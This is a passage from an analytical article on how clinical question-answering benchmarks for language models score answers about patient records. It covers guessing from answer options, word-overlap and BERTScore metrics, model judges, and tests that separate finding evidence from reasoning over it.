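| EHR-DS-QA, free text | 7B | 24.8 | 29.9 | 62.5 | 64.8 |
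| EHR-DS-QA, free text | 32B | 20.2 | 22.2 | 57.2 | 59.1 |
| RadQA, span | 7B | 39.1 | 38.9 | 62.6 | 63.0 |
| RadQA, span | 32B | 3.9 | 3.8 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| CliniQG4QA, span | 7B | 27.0 | 27.0 | 68.9 | 69.1 |
| CliniQG4QA, span | 32B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 80.5 | 79.8 |

The multiple-choice figures are percentages of correct answers. For the other figures, Qwen2.5-32B itself acted as judge and graded answers for correctness from 1 to 5, and AlMannaa and colleagues converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 100. An average of 50 can therefore mean that half the answers were right or that all were half right. Their other scoring methods sometimes give different results from the judge's grades.

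With no notes, Qwen2.5-32B picked the right option 58.3% of the time, almost three times the 20% expected by chance. A model can score this well without knowing anything about the patient. If it could always rule out three of the five options and guessed between the other two, it would get 50%.

The 91.0% that the same model scored with all the notes therefore overstates how much it got from the record. One way to correct for this is to look only at the questions it would have missed without the record:

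share gained from the record = (score with record − score without) ÷ (100 − score without)

This comes to 78% for the 32B model and 56% for the 7B model. The gap is 22 points here but 12 on the ordinary score, because guessing raises the weaker model's ordinary score too. The formula assumes that a model given the record still correctly answers every question it got right without it, which is probably true for most of those questions.

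Without notes or answer options, the larger model's score falls to 0.7, which means that the judge gave nearly every answer the lowest grade. The model's higher score without notes therefore came mostly from the options, which show what a plausible answer looks like, so the model only has to recognise the best one.

When the models received the patient's other notes, the 32B model's free-text score rose from 0.7 to 25.6. AlMannaa and colleagues conclude that these notes contain useful information, and they may well, since a radiology report can mention the diagnosis that the missing discharge summary would have given. But the 32B model's multiple-choice score barely changed (58.3 to 58.7), which would be odd if the notes had given it much information about the patient. Its free-text score may have risen simply because having notes made it more likely to answer. The 7B model gained eight points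 on multiple choice, so the notes seem to have helped it more.

Giving a model all the notes instead of only the relevant ones tests whether it can still find the evidence among other text. The 32B model's multiple-choice score barely changed (90.3 to 91.0), but its free-text score fell from 76.0 to 67.9. This is probably because each multiple-choice option gives the model something specific to search for, while in free text it has to work out what belongs in the answer.

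The size of the free-text drop is uncertain, however. AlMannaa and colleagues list a score of 77.0 for the same model with all the notes in their significance tests, which use the full set of questions, and that would mean no drop. The main results may give more weight to patients with long records, where the drop was larger. For records above 8,000 tokens, the free-text score fell from 74.2 to 62.5, while the multiple-choice score again hardly changed. HuatuoGPT-o1 scored slightly higher in both formats when given all the notes, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model.

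Whether reasoning appears to help also depends on the question format. In free text, with only the relevant notes, QwQ-32B scored 82.0 against 76.0 for Qwen2.5-32B. On multiple choice, it scored slightly lower, 87.6 against 90.3. If the questions reward reasoning at all, the benefit seems harder to detect when answer options are provided.

### Memorising or guessing?

When given no notes, the smaller model beat the larger one on every set of free-text and span questions. AlMannaa and colleagues interpret this as stronger memorisation in smaller models, meaning that these models had seen the data in training and could recall it. The lead on the two free-text sets was statistically significant in five of six comparisons, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the tests don't show what caused it.

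A simpler explanation is the grading. The judge's instructions give the lowest grade both to an answer with no correct claims and to a complete failure to answer, so a model that declines because it has no record scores the same as one that invents an entirely wrong answer. If the larger model usually declines and the smaller one usually guesses, the smaller one will score higher whenever some of its guesses are right.

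The span questions support this explanation. AlMannaa and colleagues also computed BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by meaning. Almost any sentence on a similar topic scores fairly high. With no notes, the 7B model scored 74.1 on CliniQG4QA, although most of its answers were wrong, while the 32B model scored 2.2. Wrong answers alone would be unlikely to score that low, so the 32B model probably returned nothing for most questions. On RadQA, the 7B model scored 70.7 and the 32B model scored 10.4.

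Multiple choice is a useful check because a model that would otherwise decline must pick an answer. The larger model led in this format, 58.3 to 51.5, whereas the smaller one should have led here as well if it had memorised more. QwQ-32B also beat HuatuoGPT-o1, 59.2 to 51.1.

Guessing can also explain how a 7B model scored 39.1 on RadQA without the report. Many findings that doctors ask about in RadQA are absent, so "No pneumothorax" is often a safe reply. The judge also gives some credit for a single correct claim.

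This evidence doesn't rule out memorisation. MIMIC's access rules make it less likely that the notes were in the models' training data, but copies could have leaked. On EHR-DS-QA both models apparently wrote real answers, with BERTScores above 72, and the smaller one still scored almost five points higher. Researchers could settle the question by telling both models to guess and then checking the answers for details that no guess would produce, such as an unusual laboratory value.

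Missing answers can distort scores even when the model has the record. In *EHRNote-ChatQA*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026) ran 24 newer models on EHRNoteQA's multiple-choice questions. Ministral-3-14B returned an empty response to 310 of the 962 questions and so scored only 64%, while the much smaller Ministral-3-3B scored 84%.

### Newer models and stricter questions

The same tests show that EHRNoteQA's multiple-choice version no longer separates strong models from weak ones. GPT-5.4 scored 95.4%, and Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 92.3%. In 2024, GPT-4 had already scored 97% on the shorter records and 95% on the longer ones, though its scores may have been higher because it was used to write the questions.

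Kim and colleagues built a benchmark that makes guessing harder. It has 8,036 multiple-choice questions about the discharge summaries of 967 patients. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the questions, to avoid any that medical knowledge alone could answer. They also encouraged it to repeat drugs or diagnoses from the right option in some of the wrong ones, so that a model can't simply choose the option with familiar terms. Twelve medical experts then reviewed the questions. Only testing models without the summaries would show how well these precautions work, since a model may still be able to eliminate wrong options.

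After each question, a second one asks which sections of which notes support the answer. On average, the models were 22 points less accurate on these than on the first questions:

| Model | Answer correct | Source correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 88.4% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.9% | 93.2% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 88.8% | 59.1% | 53.6% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 83.0% | 44.8% | 37.5% |

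Qwen3-4B gave the correct answer but the wrong source for about 35% of the questions. Some of those answers, though not necessarily all, may be lucky guesses or eliminations. The right source is the smallest set of sections that fully supports the answer, and some wrong options add an irrelevant section to that set, so a model could have read the right passage and still chosen the wrong source. For the strongest models, this percentage is small enough that guessing can't explain many of their correct answers.

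Kim and colleagues also had 23 of the models answer a sample of the questions in free text. Models that did well in one format did well in the other, with a correlation of 0.95. This is a good argument for using multiple choice to compare models, since it is easier to grade. But the correlation doesn't show that both formats require the same work. A stronger model is likely to be better at both eliminating options and writing answers, so the two formats could rank models similarly even if their scores measure different abilities.

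### Questions that share no words with the evidence

Even without answer options, a model can still find an answer by matching words in the question to words in the text. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed to prevent this. It is a variant of the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which researchers hide a sentence in a long irrelevant text and ask about it. In the usual version, the question and the hidden sentence share words, and Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI systems, describes it as a test of lexical retrieval, or finding text by its wording.

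In NoLiMa, the question and the hidden sentence that answers it share almost no words. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the hidden sentence is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, a model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and make that connection while it reads.

GPT-4o answered 99.3% of NoLiMa's questions correctly in short texts but only 69.7% in texts of 32,000 tokens. Its accuracy on the short texts shows that it had the necessary knowledge, but in the longer ones it was less able to recognise the relevant sentence among so many others. Reasoning models had the same problem. OpenAI's o1, the best of them in a separate comparison, lost almost 70% of its original performance at 32,000 tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI language models struggle to connect the dots in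 long texts*.

Newer results exist for small models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compares NoLiMa with a more ordinary question-answering task:

| Model | Task | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | NoLiMa | 36.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary questions | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | NoLiMa | 30.6% | 4.0% |
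| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary questions | 85.2% | 75.4% |

Both models do reasonably well on ordinary questions at 32,000 tokens, so they can handle a text of that length. They do badly on NoLiMa even at 4,000 tokens, but the reason is less clear, because a small model may not know where the opera house is. A technique that uses the question to adjust how the model encodes word positions raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7% to 56.5%. That change is unlikely to have taught the model any geography, so at least part of the problem must be finding the sentence. The strongest models of December 2026 are far more capable than these two and may do much better.

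A model could answer a NoLiMa question correctly by luck. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts the test so that models must also cite the hidden sentence, in texts of up to a million characters. One variant adds a second sentence that contradicts common knowledge. For example, it might place the Semper Opera House in Hamburg. A model that answers from memory would give a different answer from one that follows the text.

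Clinical questions often resemble NoLiMa's. Yue and colleagues point out that a model that easily finds "Flagyl" may miss it when the doctor asks about metronidazole, the drug's generic name. On emrQA questions whose terms they had replaced with synonyms, DocReader scored about 5% higher when given information from a medical vocabulary database. Large language models already know most drug synonyms. The naproxen in the invented patient's orthopaedic note is harder to find, because a question about bleeding risk contains neither the drug's name nor a synonym for it. A high score on emrQA would be weak evidence that a model can find that line.

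### Is an easy question a bad question?

Much of what clinicians want from a record can simply be looked up. When Pampari and colleagues analysed their templates, the most common subjects were test results (11%), drugs for a given problem (9%) and whether the patient has a particular problem (8%). They also cite an older study in which physicians mostly failed to find the information they were looking for. A model that can reliably find one dose among several hundred notes is useful even if it only matches the name of the drug.

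Some evidence suggests that easy questions can also identify useful models. Kweon and colleagues had three clinicians grade 19 models' answers to questions that other medical experts had written about discharge summaries. They then measured how closely each clinician's ranking of the models correlated with the rankings from several benchmarks, with 1 meaning an identical order. EHRNoteQA had the highest correlations, at 0.73 to 0.81. But emrQA reached 0.65 to 0.70, and for two of the three clinicians it correlated more closely than MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions that involve no patient record. All 19 were open models from 2024 or earlier, and their general ability varied widely, which tends to raise such correlations.

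Easy questions are therefore a fault only when someone reports the score as evidence of reasoning. emrQA is a reasonable test of whether a model can find a drug by name, apart from its broken answers. Questions that a model can answer by guessing from the options are harder to defend, because guessing requires neither lookup nor reasoning over the record. A model that chooses "antibiotics" because doctors usually treat cellulitis that way will choose the same for a patient whose doctors did something else, and a doctor needs the record most for such a patient.

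## What do scores for free-text answers reward?

A free-text question gives a model no options to guess from, but someone has to decide whether the written answer is right. Cahoon and colleagues tested 38 combinations of model and method on 508 questions, which produced more than 19,000 answers, far more than their clinicians could read. Researchers therefore grade most answers with a formula or another language model, and the choice of grading method can change which model scores highest.

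### Counting shared words

Exact match gives an answer 1 point if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, usually ignoring capital letters and punctuation. This suits a laboratory value such as 1.6 mg/dL, but it suits full sentences less well because two people rarely word them identically. *MedLoCoMo* uses a looser version for questions that can't be answered from the record. A program checks whether the model's whole reply is on a list of accepted phrases, such as "cannot be determined" and "not mentioned". A model that replies "the record does not say when dialysis began" has declined correctly, but it gets no credit unless that wording is on the list. Two of the tested models, Lingshu-32B and MediPhi, scored 0.0% on these questions. They may have given answers to all of them, or they may have declined in wording that isn't on the list.

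Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

precision = shared words ÷ words in the answer

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. A model therefore can't score well by writing one word that is likely to be right or a page that happens to contain the answer. Before counting, *MedLoCoMo* converts both texts to lower case and removes punctuation and articles ("a", "an", "the"). If either text contains commas, it also compares the comma-separated items one by one and keeps the higher of the two scores.

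Suppose the question is what happened to the invented patient's warfarin, and the reference answer is "warfarin was stopped after a gastrointestinal bleed in 2021", which has eight words without the article. The false answer "warfarin was continued after a gastrointestinal bleed in 2021" also has eight and shares seven of them, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.875. "Anticoagulation ended because of bleeding" is correct, if less specific, but it scores 0 because "bleed" and "bleeding" count as different words and no other words match.

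ROUGE, a family of scores that researchers developed for summaries, has the same weakness. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) defines ROUGE-1 as the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L takes the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between, and divides its length by the length of the reference. Here are the scores for the two answers above and for a fuller correct one, with articles included for ROUGE:

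| Answer | Correct? | Token F1 | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin was continued after a gastrointestinal bleed in 2021 | No | 0.875 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The patient's doctors stopped warfarin in August 2021 because of a gastrointestinal bleed | Yes | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Anticoagulation ended because of bleeding | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

METEOR, another word-overlap score, also matches word stems and synonyms, so it would pair "bleed" with "bleeding". AlMannaa and colleagues found that it still scores correct answers too low when their wording differs from the reference. In one case, a model correctly answered "diffuse ischemic bowel", but the reference was a long narrative and the METEOR score was low.

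*ClinicalBench* (2026) has questions that span several hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV and grades answers by looking for expected keywords. On questions about what had changed, one system scored 100%, but a physician who graded the answers accepted none of them by a strict standard and 46.7% by a lenient one. The keyword scorer gave credit for drug names without checking the comparison between the drugs, so it was in effect measuring retrieval on questions that require inference.

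Overall, though, the scorer was more often too strict. Of 240 answers, it rejected 97 that the physician accepted and accepted 13 that the physician rejected. On family history, the physician accepted about 90% of one system's answers, but the scorer gave it 0% because the answers, though reasonable, were hedged and lacked the expected words. *ClinicalBench* traces 63% of the wrongful rejections and 85% of the wrongful acceptances to errors in the reference answers, which a better scoring formula would not fix.

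Word overlap can also reward a model for writing what doctors usually write. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) compares summaries by models with summaries by physicians. Most of the facts in the physicians' summaries had no identifiable support in the material the models received. For a general-purpose model, ROUGE-L correlated at 0.49 with how much of this unsupported content the model reproduced, but at only 0.10 with how much of the supported content it recovered. For a medical model, the figures were 0.42 and 0.21. The paper studies summaries, but the same problem could affect any question-answering benchmark whose reference answers contain facts that aren't in the record.

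### Comparing meanings

BERTScore replaces identical words with similar ones. A language model turns each word into a vector that depends on the words around it, and a program then compares the vectors by their cosine:

precision = average, over the words in the answer, of the highest similarity to any word in the reference

recall = average, over the words in the reference, of the highest similarity to any word in the answer

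The final score combines the two as in token F1. AlMannaa and colleagues used a version of BERT trained on clinical text.

The main difficulty with BERTScore is that it gives high scores even to poor answers. On EHRNoteQA's free-text questions, Qwen2.5-32B scored 66.6 without any notes, even though the model judge gave nearly all of those answers the lowest grade. A score of 66.6 therefore does not mean that two thirds of the answers were right. With all the notes, the model scored 81.5, which is only 45% of the way from 66.6 to a perfect score. A perfect score requires text almost identical to the reference answer.

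Even poor answers get a high BERTScore, so the differences between models shrink to a few points. The four models that AlMannaa and colleagues tested scored between 78.2 and 81.5 when given all the notes. BERTScore probably also rates "stopped" and "continued" as fairly similar, since doctors use both words in the same kinds of sentence.

BERTScore still tends to agree with people better than plain word counts do. *MORQA* (2025) compares automatic scores with human ratings of answers to medical questions. ROUGE-1's correlations with the ratings ranged from 0.04 to 0.46, with most below 0.2, while BERTScore's ranged from 0.18 to 0.57. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025) examines 28 systems that answered questions about 100 patients from their clinical notes. When clinicians had written the reference answers, BERTScore was a strong signal for ranking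 the systems by how well they answered the question. It was less reliable for single answers, as expected, because many of the errors on individual answers cancel out in an average over 100 patients. Such a score could therefore help a hospital choose between two systems, but not help a doctor decide whether to trust one answer.

An entailment score measures more directly whether an answer agrees with the reference. It comes from a model trained to estimate the probability that one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In principle, this handles both warfarin answers, because "continued" contradicts the reference, while "anticoagulation ended" follows from it if the model has learned that warfarin is an anticoagulant. Scores without notes are also lower on this measure. Qwen2.5-32B's entailment score on EHRNoteQA rose from 11.3 without notes to 55.3 with all of them.

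Entailment models can misjudge answers because of their phrasing. AlMannaa and colleagues describe a case in which the model classified "no risk" and "low acute risk" as contradictory. Whether this was an error is debatable, since the two phrases do differ. In another case, the question was what had caused a patient's acute kidney injury. Gastroenteritis had led to severe dehydration, which had damaged the kidneys. The reference answer was gastroenteritis, but "dehydration" would also have been correct.

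### When the scores disagree

Entailment and BERTScore both penalise an answer that contains more than the reference. The judge used by AlMannaa and colleagues did not. Its instructions for grading correctness told it to give full marks even if the answer added details, as long as none of them contradicted the reference. These rules affect the comparison between the reasoning model QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. On EHRNoteQA's free-text questions, with all the notes, the results were:

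| Score | QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Resamples in which QwQ-32B did not lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctness | 81.0 | 77.0 | 0.0% |
| Entailment | 59.7 | 62.7 | 95.7% |
| BERTScore | 82.2 | 82.6 | 99.8% |

For the last column, AlMannaa and colleagues randomly resampled the questions 5,000 times and counted how often QwQ-32B failed to score higher. They report that QwQ-32B was significantly better on judged correctness but not on the other two scores. However, they tested only for an advantage for QwQ-32B. If QwQ-32B fails to score higher in 99.8% of the resamples, Qwen2.5-32B is almost certainly ahead on that score. On EHR-DS-QA, where each question concerns one note, QwQ-32B had no significant advantage on any score.

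AlMannaa and colleagues conclude that reasoning models give answers that go beyond the reference but remain compatible with it. Compatible details can still be false. In the answer "Doctors stopped warfarin after a gastrointestinal bleed in 2021 and restarted it in 2022," the second half is wrong for the invented patient, but nothing in the reference contradicts it, so the answer would get full marks under these instructions. The judge was given only the question, the answer and the reference, so it couldn't check the claim against the record. A separate faithfulness grade was meant to catch unsupported claims. Some of the answers that the researchers examined by hand scored high on correctness but low on faithfulness, for instance because the model had added a recommendation that the evidence didn't support.

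QwQ-32B's advantage could therefore come from better reasoning, more detail or both. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) lists several biases that earlier research found in model judges, including preferences for longer answers, for answers in a certain position and for the judge's own answers. The last is unlikely to explain the advantage, because the judge here was Qwen2.5-32B and a preference for its own answers would have worked against QwQ-32B.

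*MedLoCoMo* contains a full reversal. These are the results for three of its models on the answerable questions:

| Model | Token F1 | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.1 | 56.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.4 | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.1 | 64.2% |

The best model by one score is the worst by the other. Answer length is a likely cause, because *MedLoCoMo* limits its reference answers to ten words. One of its sample questions asks which condition led doctors to escalate a patient's antibiotics, and the reference is "worsening pneumonia". If a model replies "The doctors escalated antibiotics because the patient's pneumonia was worsening", two of its eight words match, not counting articles. Recall is 1 and precision is 0.25, so a correct answer gets an F1 of 0.4. A model that writes whole sentences can therefore score lower than one that writes two or three words, even if it is right more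 often.

On questions about a single admission, the gap is wider. GPT-5.1 scored 28.2 on F1 and Qwen3.5-27B scored 40.4, but the judge accepted 88.4% of GPT-5.1's answers and 80.8% of Qwen3.5-27B's. The judge is more credible than F1 here because it only had to give a yes or no on answers with very short references, and *MedLoCoMo* reports that several candidate judges and human reviewers all reached the same decisions in an earlier check.

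### How well do model judges agree with clinicians?

Agreement is harder to reach when the criterion is less clear. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one study in which a model judge and people agreed closely on clinical summaries, and another in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends checking a judge against physicians on each criterion separately.

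A judge can also have a high overall agreement rate and still be useless. *MAM-AI* (2026) compares five judges with physicians on 6,853 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians marked most criteria as met, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with them most of the time. The lenient judges were nearly perfect on criteria that the physicians had marked as met and did very badly on the others. GPT-5 was too strict, marking criteria as met almost 19 points less often than the physicians did.

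In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judges decided whether 50 answers showed appropriate uncertainty. GPT-5.5 accepted 16 answers that the clinicians' consensus rejected, and rejected only one that the consensus accepted. The other three judges also erred mostly on the lenient side. But the more lenient clinician accepted 70% of the answers, compared with 54% for the consensus, and only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than that clinician. Some of the judges' apparent leniency therefore depends on whose standard is treated as correct.

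Model judges share some of the faults of word counting. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) finds that they rely more than human experts on surface overlap with the reference, and that they often fail to notice when an answer is off target or wrong in context. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, suggests that one judge with clear grading rules may be enough for structured checks of facts. For judgments that need more knowledge, researchers can give the judge guidelines or the patient's record. With the record, a judge could check whether doctors restarted the warfarin.

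### Counting facts

Cahoon and colleagues gave their judge a narrower task. A model splits the reference and the answer into single statements, or facts, and the judge decides for each one whether the other text supports it:

fact recall = facts in the reference that the answer supports ÷ all facts in the reference

fact precision = facts in the answer that the reference supports ÷ all facts in the answer

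The warfarin reference might split into three facts: doctors stopped warfarin, the patient had a gastrointestinal bleed, and the bleed was in 2021. The false answer gets the last two right, so its recall and precision are both two thirds. These scores are lower than its F1 of 0.875, but still high for an answer that gets the main point backwards. "Anticoagulation ended because of bleeding" has high precision because the reference supports it, but low recall because it omits the drug, the site of the bleed and the year. These formulas weight every fact equally, and Cahoon and colleagues leave weighting by clinical importance to future work.

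They checked the judge on 50 answers against two annotators trained in clinical informatics. Their measure was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Decision | Judge and annotator 1 | Judge and annotator 2 | Annotators 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts for recall | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Facts for precision | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The judge agreed with the annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other. Agreement was much lower on broader questions. When the judge and two physicians chose the more relevant of two answers, the judge's kappa was 0.39 with one physician and 0.03 with the other. The physicians' kappa with each other was only 0.29, so there was no reliable human standard for assessing the judge.

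Fact precision ranged from 0.17 to 0.63 across models and methods. It was low mostly because the models included true details that the reference left out. Cahoon and colleagues checked the facts in answers to a sample of 50 questions against the patients' records and found support for 99.2% of them. For these models, which include Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, a judge that ignores extra detail would seldom reward a made-up fact. The same may not be true of QwQ-32B, which is an older and weaker model.

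A reference answer can also be too narrow because it covers only one of several reasonable readings of the question. If doctors were asked about the invented patient's history with anticoagulants, one would list every drug since 2019, another would give the current drug and dose, and a third would focus on the bleed. If the reference lists every drug, a good answer that gives only the current drug and dose gets low recall.

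To see how much this matters, Cahoon and colleagues took 100 of their questions and had a model generate other readings that differed in period, focus or level of detail, and write a reference answer for each. Four physicians reviewed them and accepted at least one additional reading for 87 questions, and about three on average. The researchers then regraded the existing answers against all the accepted references and kept the best score for each answer. Fact recall rose by 0.12 and fact precision by 0.14.

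These increases are upper estimates of how much a single reference understates the models' performance. The best of several scores can never be lower than the first, and an answer may match one of four references partly by luck. A reference based on a narrower reading of the question may also contain fewer facts to recall. The effect on rankings is harder to dismiss, because although the best and worst combinations kept their places, Kimi K2.6, given the most recent 180,000 tokens of each record, moved from tenth to fourth in recall. Small differences in the middle of a ranking may therefore reflect which interpretation of the question the reference was based on. Even with this generous grading, the models left out facts.

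### Scoring the search

Researchers checking whether a search program found the evidence must also choose between measuring shared words and measuring meaning. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (Basu, 2026) compared several ways of picking sentences from Stanford patients' records for Qwen2.5-7B to read. The pilot used 83 instructions, mostly questions, with reference answers by clinicians.

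Word overlap and a language-model judge gave the final answers very different scores. Asked "Does this patient take lisinopril?", the model replied in one case that lisinopril "is mentioned in the medication assessment section". The word-overlap score counted that as fully correct because it contains the drug's name. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rejected it because it doesn't answer the question. By word overlap, a search that reranks its results scored 9.6% and Basu's method of selecting sentences scored 8.4%. The judge's scores were 1.2% and 25.3%. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also ranked Basu's method higher. No clinician graded the answers, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

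To score the search itself, Basu first counted a success if any selected sentence shared a content word of at least four letters with the reference answer. By this measure, keyword search (BM25) found the evidence for 98.8% of the instructions. The rule is so loose that the outdated medication list from 2024 would count as evidence for why doctors stopped the invented patient's warfarin, because it contains "warfarin". Basu then used an entailment model to check whether a selected sentence followed from the evidence, or the evidence from it, and the success rate fell to 45.8% (38 of 83).

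The difference matters when diagnosing why a model fails. The judge marked only two of Qwen2.5-7B's 83 answers correct when the model used keyword search. If a shared word counts as finding the evidence, the search missed the evidence for just one instruction, and nearly all of the 81 wrong answers look like failures to use evidence that the model had. Under the entailment test, the search missed the evidence for 43 of them. That count is also rough, because the entailment model is small and accepts a match in either direction, which could let a vague sentence such as "the patient had a bleed" pass.

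## How can an experiment separate finding evidence from reasoning over it?

Basu's count of missed evidence rose from one instruction to 43 when the test for evidence became stricter. An experimenter can avoid relying on such a test by having the model answer the same question twice, once with only the preselected evidence and once with the full record. If the model answers wrongly with only the evidence, a failed search can't be the reason.

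For example, a researcher could ask a model whether the invented patient's apixaban dose is still the recommended one. In the evidence-only setting, the model would get the diagnosis, birth date, current dose, and the weight and creatinine from November 2025. If it approves the 5 mg dose, it either lacks the dosing rule or has misapplied it. If it answers correctly in this setting but incorrectly with the full record, the error comes from working with the full record.

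AlMannaa and colleagues ran a coarse version of this comparison by giving models either the relevant notes or all the notes. The relevant notes were whole documents, so the models still had to find the right passage.

### A test on pregnancy histories

*ObGynLongBench* makes the comparison with individual pieces of evidence. Each of its 1,500 questions concerns a decision at one point in a pregnancy, and the questions are drawn from 976 patient histories at a single Chinese hospital. A language model first extracted decision rules from obstetrics textbooks and guidelines, including the condition that triggers each rule, the evidence it requires and the possible courses of action. A program then searched the histories for patients to whom a rule might apply, and an agent checked the candidates.

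One group of questions concerns intrahepatic cholestasis of pregnancy, a liver disorder that causes itching and raises bile acid levels in the blood. The right time to deliver depends on those levels and on how far the pregnancy has advanced. For each decision about when to deliver, language models wrote a four-option question, selected the supporting evidence and set a cutoff date. The developers hid everything after the cutoff, along with diagnoses and other entries from the same day that would give away the answer.

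Models did most of this work, so it could easily contain mistakes. Three resident physicians who had not helped build the benchmark each reviewed the same 100 questions against the patients' histories. By majority, they judged 96 of the intended answers correct, one incorrect and three uncertain, and found 98 of the questions clear and clinically meaningful. They saw the intended answers while judging them, which probably made them more likely to agree than if they had answered the questions themselves. Still, faulty intended answers are unlikely to explain more than a few percentage points of the models' error rates.

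The developers tested 17 models with the evidence only, with the full record up to the decision (30,800 tokens on average) and with the records from the day of the decision plus a basic patient profile. These are the percentages of correct answers for eight of the models and the average for all 17:

| Model | Evidence only | Full record | Loss | Same-day records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 79.1 | 68.7 | 10.4 | 67.1 |
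| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.8 | 64.4 | 14.4 | 61.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.2 | 60.7 | 17.5 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.4 | 64.9 | 12.5 | 62.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.5 | 59.8 | 15.7 | 58.5 |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 (medical) | 74.9 | 53.9 | 21.0 | 55.8 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B (medical) | 64.0 | 41.3 | 22.7 | 48.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 58.7 | 51.1 | 7.6 | 48.6 |
| Average of all 17 | 73.0 | 58.5 | 14.5 | 56.4 |

Each model's score has a margin of error of two to three points. All 17 models lost accuracy with the full record, and for most of them the loss was far too large to be due to chance.

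In *ObGynLongBench*, the average model got 41.5% of the questions wrong when it had the full record and 27% wrong when it had the evidence. About two thirds of the errors would therefore remain if someone picked out the evidence for the model. *ObGynLongBench* identifies the use of evidence in the record as a key bottleneck, but for these models, gaps in knowledge and inference seem to matter more than the difficulty of working with the record.

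That balance could be different for stronger models. The commercial models in the test are fast, cheap versions, and many of the others are small enough to run on a single graphics card. The developers also turned off the open models' reasoning mode because it often overflowed the context window. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what the best models of December 2026 would achieve. The loss within each model is easier to interpret because the model's settings stayed the same.

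Adding the whole earlier history to the same-day records raised average accuracy by only two points. The same-day records may be enough for many of the questions, or the older evidence may help while the extra text does harm. Three models did worse with the full record than with the same-day records. *ObGynLongBench* links this to context windows shorter than 256,000 tokens, but Phi-4-mini and Gemma-4-E4B also have short windows, and they gained 2.5 and 4.6 points. The three that did worse are all medical models, so their training may have contributed.

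The benchmark also divides the questions into three levels by the evidence they need:

- **Level 1** needs one visible finding, such as a high bile-acid result. With the full record, the 17 models averaged 61.0%.
- **Level 2** needs several findings from about the same time, such as blood pressure and protein in the urine. The average was 58.9%.
- **Level 3** needs evidence from earlier visits, for instance to establish whether high blood pressure began before the twentieth week. The average was 54.2%.

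Gemini-3-Flash did best on level 2, so the order doesn't hold for every model. The averages fit the idea that scattered evidence is harder to find, but a rule that compares several months may also be harder to apply. Evidence-only scores for each level would help separate these explanations, but the main results give them only for all questions together.

Errors also tended to cluster by patient. Among 240 patients with two questions each, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 61% of the second questions correctly if it had got the first one right, and 49% if it hadn't. Some histories may be harder to read, or two questions about the same patient may require the same medical knowledge. Gemini-3-Flash showed almost no such difference.

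### Estimating how often a model finds the evidence

Gemini-3-Flash lost 10.4 points with the full record, but it probably missed the evidence for more than 10.4% of the questions. A model that misses the evidence can still pick the right option by luck or from medical knowledge. A simple formula takes this into account:

accuracy with the full record = f × a + (1 − f) × g

Here f is the share of questions for which the model finds the evidence, a is its accuracy once it has found it, and g is its accuracy when it has missed it. If the evidence-only score is a fair estimate of a, the formula can be solved for f:

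f = (accuracy with the full record − g) ÷ (a − g)

For Gemini-3-Flash, a is 79.1% and the full-record accuracy is 68.7%. If the model guesses at random among the four options when it misses the evidence, g is 25% and f is 43.7 ÷ 54.1, or about 0.81. If it gets half of those questions right, g is 50% and f is 18.7 ÷ 29.1, or about 0.64. The same two scores could therefore come from a model that misses the evidence for about a fifth of the questions or from one that misses it for more than a third.

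The choice of g can also affect comparisons between models. Phi-4-mini's evidence-only score was just 58.7%, so its score had less room to fall. Its drop of 7.6 points, though smaller than Gemini-3-Flash's, therefore doesn't show that it is better at finding evidence. With g at 25% for both models, f is 0.77 for Phi-4-mini and 0.81 for Gemini-3-Flash. With g at 40%, the values are 0.59 and 0.73.

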